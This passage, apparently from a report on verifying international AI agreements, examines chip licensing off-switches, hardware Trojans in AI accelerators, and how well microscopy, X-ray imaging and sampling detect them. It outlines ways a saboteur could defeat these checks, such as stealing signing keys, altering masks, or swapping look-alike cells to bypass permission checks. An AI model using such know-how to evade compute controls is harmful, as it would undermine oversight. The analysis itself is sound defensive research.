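An off-switch gives every chip the same weakness. Petrie's design wires the licensing key permanently into the circuit, so someone who stole the matching private key could license those chips for as long as the chips worked. If the authoriser lost the key, the chips would stop permanently once their last licences ran out. Signing keys have been stolen before, as in early 2022, when hackers took two code-signing certificates from NVIDIA. Criminals soon used them to make malicious software look like the company's own.

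Petrie proposes keeping the keys in security modules, storing backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were divided evenly among 20 keys, stealing one key would unlock 50,000 of them. Each licence could also require signatures from several parties. Suppose three out of five signatures are needed and each party has a 5 per cent chance of having its key stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three keys is about 0.1 per cent.

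But requiring more signatures makes it easier to shut the chips down. The chips stop unless enough parties sign, so under a three-of-five rule any three parties could switch off every chip by not signing. If all five had to sign, one government could do it alone. This is relevant to the objection Ansari considers most serious, that many states would refuse to give anyone else such power over their chips.

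Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest limiting this power with a minimum set of rules that the chips would always accept, such as a maximum cluster size. A country that lost its licences could then still use its chips in small groups. But Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that nobody could fix a security flaw in those rules without the users' cooperation.

Licence length involves a similar compromise. With daily licences, a stolen chip stops within a day of use, but an outage at the authoriser could halt compliant data centres just as quickly. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Petrie suggests licences that last several days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

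Buyers may not trust the mechanism even if the keys are safe. Under the FlexHEG proposal, the design would be public, outsiders could examine randomly chosen chips, and the mechanism would send nothing out without the owner's approval. These measures address the fear of spying, though finding hidden changes to the silicon is a separate problem. They don't address buyers' fear that their chips will be switched off, which is the mechanism's purpose. As with location checks, wary buyers might turn to other suppliers.

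Many agreements could work without a remote off-switch. Petrie and Aarne write that tamper-evident enclosures are enough for verification when inspectors can visit and governments can respond to what they find. The case for a remote off-switch is strongest for smuggled chips, because inspectors don't know where to look.

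## Whether the silicon matches its design

Signed reports and built-in limits depend on the factory having made the chip its designers intended. A chip has *hardware integrity* if its circuits do what the disclosed design specifies and nothing else. A *hardware Trojan* is a deliberate, hidden change to those circuits, such as one that leaks a secret key or shuts the chip down when a particular signal arrives.

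A Trojan can make a signed report with a valid signature worthless. The attestation key and the circuits that measure the firmware are both inside the chip, so a Trojan could leak the key or supply the expected hashes while other firmware runs. Baker and colleagues point out that the first piece of firmware also reports on itself, so a malicious version could hide its own changes. They also warn that a security module with an open, well-tested design could be a decoy with no working connection to the rest of the chip.

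Built-in limits have the same weakness. A saboteur who altered the design of Petrie's security block before manufacture would alter all 10,000 copies on every chip the factory made.

### From bought-in blocks to the finished package

Many companies handle a chip before it reaches a data centre, and each stage offers a different opportunity.

| Stage | What happens | What a saboteur could do |
|---|---|---|
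| Bought-in blocks | The designer licenses ready-made circuits from other firms | Hide a Trojan in a block that many chips share |
| Layout | Software turns the design into the exact position of every transistor and wire | Tamper with the software, so that the layout contains the Trojan |
| Masks | The factory turns the layout into masks, the stencils for printing each layer | Swap a few circuits in the file on its way to the masks |
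| Fabrication | The factory builds the layers on silicon | Change the chemical treatment of some transistors but not their shape |
| Packaging | A plant mounts the chip in a package, often with memory | Add a chip or substitute another |

Comparing a finished chip with its layout won't reveal a Trojan added before the layout was finished, because the two will match. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) examines attacks on the software that chip designers use. In trials on an open-source set of design tools, compromising a tool or software it depended on affected the design files and later stages.

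Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person with access to the files could make the change at the mask stage, and the factory would then reproduce it without anyone else knowing. They think no practical defence exists against a factory that is malicious throughout and can change anything.

Under a treaty, the chip's designer may be a suspect as well. Inspectors must then establish that the layout contains no back door and that the chips match the layout. Baker and colleagues suggest working back from a scanned chip to its circuit diagram, as companies already do when they investigate faulty chips or patent disputes. Inspectors could also rerun the design software and compare the results, but this can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for one modern chip, and the software doesn't always produce the same layout twice. Baker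 and colleagues list comparing a scanned layout with its design as an open problem.

### What each method can see

| Method | Finest detail | Time | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical tests | No image | Short | Yes |
| Power and timing comparison | No image | Short | Yes |
| Infrared photography | About 500 nanometres | Short | Yes |
| Electron microscopy | A few nanometres | 23–53 hours for 1–2 square millimetres | No |
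| X-ray ptychography | 4 nanometres | 40 hours for a speck | In principle |

In an electrical test, the factory feeds signals into the chip and checks what comes out. These tests are meant to catch accidental faults, and they miss some. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) states that the number of defective data-centre chips that pass is at least ten times the industry's target. A chip containing a Trojan that waits for a rare signal, like the 128-bit number in the earlier example of a sabotaged recorder, would almost certainly pass.

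Testers can also run the same program on a suspect chip and a trusted one and compare their power use or timing. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes this as a tier between electrical tests and microscopy. Most chips would pass an automated check, a person would review the few that didn't, and a laboratory would take apart the most suspicious ones.

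The paper's example is the small controllers in a drone, and an accelerator would be far harder to check. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, or roughly 8 billion small logic circuits at ten transistors each. If all of these circuits drew equal shares of the chip's 700 watts, a change to two of them would make a difference of about 0.2 millionths of a watt. The comparison also needs a chip known to be good, because comparing the chips in a batch with each other would not reveal a Trojan that all of them share.

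Infrared light passes through silicon, so a camera can photograph a chip's circuits through its back while the chip is on its circuit board. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes a setup with two infrared lamps and a digital camera with its infrared filter removed. The lamps' wavelength is 1,070 nanometres, and an ordinary lens can't resolve details much smaller than half of that. On the 28-nanometre chip in the trial described below, the average logic circuit was about 800 nanometres across, so it would show up as little more than a dot. Infrared imaging can therefore show whether a chip's large blocks are where they should be, but not whether one small circuit has been swapped for another.

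Electron microscopes show far more detail but only at the surface, because electrons don't travel far into the material, as the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* explains. To image the deeper layers, a laboratory has to strip the chip layer by layer, which destroys it.

### Forty hidden changes in four chips

Puschner, Moos and colleagues ran the best public test of electron microscopy, presented in 2023 as *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They had four research chips, one from each of the successive 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations. They couldn't alter finished chips, so one team member made ten changes to each chip's design files. The others then looked for differences between the files and the real chips without knowing what or where they were.

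Each chip consisted of hundreds of thousands of *standard cells*, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple logic operation. On each chip, four of the changes amounted to an extra cell where there should have been only filler, and six to a cell of the wrong type. The searchers ground and etched away the silicon from the back, photographed the lowest layers and used software to compare every cell with its label. Photographing each chip took 23 to 53 hours, and the comparison took 2 to 5.

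They found all 16 added cells and 21 of the 24 replaced ones. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images with a new method that compares the positions of *vias*, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots. The table covers only the replaced cells.

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
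| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The added cells caused another 21 false alarms in 2023, bringing the total to 517. Dust and debris caused 161 of them. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Puschner called the results grounds for "cautious optimism". The team expected cleaner rooms and better microscopes to help with the three misses.

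With only six replaced cells per chip, three misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 12 and 88 per cent. The changes were also random, whereas a saboteur would choose those hardest to see.

Dorschel and colleagues looked for such changes and found that better microscopes alone won't solve the problem. Some cells with opposite functions, where one outputs a 1 whenever the other outputs a 0, have their vias in the same places. The 28-nanometre cell library contained five pairs that the new method couldn't tell apart, and the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each. The 65-nanometre library had no perfect matches, but some pairs came close.

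To show what a saboteur could do with such pairs, the researchers altered the design of a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre one, made the processor treat every program as having the highest permission level. They didn't manufacture the altered processor, and testing a forbidden action would expose this crude version. A Trojan that activated only on a trigger would need more cells. Still, a similar change to a licence check could presumably make it accept every licence.

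Designers can avoid look-alike cells with little increase in a chip's area or power use. Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use the nine types of cell in the five 28-nanometre pairs. The processor's area grew by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. A saboteur could still insert the banned cells, but they would no longer look like any cell in the design. Excluding cells doesn't help against changes to the chemical treatment of transistors. Special microscopy can reveal some of those changes, but the researchers expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip.

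### Scaling up to an accelerator

Chipmakers introduced the 28-nanometre generation around 2011, and the H100 is several generations newer. No one appears to have published a comparison of a current AI accelerator with its layout. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to tell apart as they shrink.

Size is an obstacle too. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph 0.962 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip. At that speed, an H100-sized chip would take:

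820 ÷ 0.962 × 36 hours ≈ 30,700 hours, or three and a half years

This covers only the lowest layers of one chip on one microscope, and smaller features would need higher-resolution images. If false alarms per cell stayed at the 2026 rate for 28 nanometres, 8 billion cells would produce about 500,000 false alarms. Checking them at ten seconds each would take one person about 1,400 hours.

Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the work among many microscopes or electron beams, and scanning only the parts that matter most, such as the security module. Scanning one square millimetre would take about a day and a half. Inspectors who scanned only the module would still have to rule out a change elsewhere that bypassed it.

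They also suggest taking many copies of the chip, which may have up to 100 layers, and stripping each to a different layer. This works if every copy contains the same Trojan. If only one chip in a hundred is altered, it will probably have been stripped to a layer that doesn't show the Trojan.

X-ray imaging could avoid the stripping. In *ptychography*, a narrow X-ray beam scans the sample in overlapping steps, and a computer reconstructs a three-dimensional image from the way the rays scatter. Until recently, the method could resolve details only down to about 15 nanometres, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*. In *Nature* in 2024, Aidukas and colleagues reported reaching 4 nanometres on a commercial chip of the 7-nanometre generation, collecting data 170 times faster than before.

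The picture took 40 hours. Fattaruso reports in Physics Today that improvements to the X-ray beam could in theory cut this to one hour. The microscope recorded about 14,000 picture elements a second. If each is a cube 4 nanometres wide, the 40-hour picture covers about 130 cubic micrometres, or a block about 5 micrometres on each side. An H100-sized chip with circuits 5 micrometres deep contains about 32 million such blocks. At an hour per block, imaging them all would take about 3,600 years, and imaging a patch a tenth of a millimetre wide would take 16 days.

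The method also needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, so inspectors couldn't bring it to the chips. In their 2025 conference talk *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz said electron microscopy still had better resolution. They see the advantage of X-rays as the ability to image a whole chip without damaging it. For now, X-rays are better suited to examining a suspicious spot than to approving a chip.

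### How many chips to destroy

Since detailed inspection is slow and usually destructive, a verifier can examine only a sample. If a share *f* of the chips is altered and the verifier examines *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of chips are altered, a random sample of 299 has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹) of including at least one altered chip. The cost column uses about $47,000 per chip, based on Cankaya's figure of $12 million for a pod of 256. This figure is somewhat too high because the pod's price includes the servers, but it leaves out the laboratory work.

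| Share of chips altered | Chips to destroy for 95% confidence | Value of those chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $1.4 million |
| 1% | 299 | $14 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $140 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $1.4 billion |

The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of chips, as long as the sample is a small part of that total. Destroying 299 chips is therefore a much heavier burden for an owner of 3,000 chips than for an owner of a million. Photographing one square millimetre of each of the 299 chips would take six to seven weeks with ten microscopes.

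The formula assumes that the verifier picks chips at random from the whole supply, and that nobody can swap a chip before or after the pick. A sample taken at the factory proves little about chips that later pass through smugglers' hands. Sampling installed chips avoids this problem, but inspectors must open enclosures that are supposed to stay shut.

It also assumes that the inspection never misses an altered chip. If the inspection detects each altered chip with probability *d*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. With 1 per cent of chips altered and half of those missed, the verifier must inspect 598 chips instead of 299.

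Even that is too optimistic if the misses have a common cause. A saboteur who changes the masks alters every chip, so *f* is 100 per cent and inspecting one chip is enough if the microscope can show the change. If the saboteur has swapped two cells that look identical, the inspection will miss the swap on every chip, however many the verifier destroys. Excluding look-alike cells from the design therefore helps more than enlarging the sample.

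*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that international inspectors evaluate the chip designs and then examine a small number of randomly chosen chips, but it doesn't give a sample size. A small sample can be enough to detect changes to the masks, but not to detect a Trojan in one chip out of a thousand.

The same work also proposes putting inspectors and cameras in the factories, which it describes as feasible within a year. This could make it harder to swap a mask or run an unauthorised batch, though an inspector on the factory floor can't see a change to a file.

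### Several partial checks

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed possible attacks from design to manufacture, and their countermeasures, in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They concluded that no single technique gives enough protection, and argue for several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose sabotage would do the most damage. They propose that neutral third parties carry out the verification and that chip companies share data in ways that protect their secrets.

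Electron microscopy results support the first conclusion. Dorschel and colleagues suggest what the layers could be. They would start with strict control over who can change the design files, a ban on look-alike cells, and routine electrical and power tests, then use microscopy for chips that justify the expense.

Layering checks helps only if they miss different Trojans. Two checks that each miss half of all Trojans will together miss a quarter if their failures are independent, but still half if the same Trojans escape both. Electrical tests and microscopy complement each other because a rare trigger hides a Trojan from electrical tests but not from microscopy. None of these layers would expose a Trojan already in a design block bought from a supplier, unless someone also examined the design.

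The neutral verifier would need access to layouts that are among the chip companies' most valuable secrets. Each government would trust the results only if it believed that the other hadn't influenced the verifier.

### Doing without chips that both sides trust

Another approach is to design the verification system so that the two sides never have to trust the same chip. Cankaya and colleagues propose an edge recorder that works this way, using splitters to let each side watch the other's devices. If a Trojan in the verifier's hashing processor produced wrong hashes, the operator could detect the errors by recomputing the hashes.

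*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the idea to a larger system. The system doesn't need mutually trusted chips and could, in principle, be built entirely from components already on sale. Guards and inspectors have to make sure the devices are correctly placed and wired, but they don't have to examine the silicon in depth.

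Each side can also protect its own devices more easily than a shared one. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier buy from suppliers it trusts, or run the same computation on devices from several suppliers and compare the results. The comparison would expose a Trojan in one device as soon as it changed a result, unless the suppliers had coordinated.

When both sides must trust a chip, it doesn't have to be an accelerator. Harack and colleagues propose narrow-purpose verification hardware, and a simple device might be fast enough even if made with 40- or 90-nanometre technology. Puschner and colleagues detected every change at those sizes, and a designer would have to avoid only one pair of indistinguishable cells in each library. This isn't an option for Petrie's security blocks, which sit among the accelerator's circuits and so have to be made in the same process.

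Watching a device from outside shows only what passes through the monitored connections. It can't show that a licence check inside an accelerator works, or that what a chip reports about itself is true, so export controls that depend on either still need some assurance about the silicon.

A country may also fear that the accelerators it bought from a rival contain a dormant off-switch. Monitoring the chips from outside cannot rule this out, because such a Trojan would send no data and leave the chip's behavior unchanged until someone triggered it.
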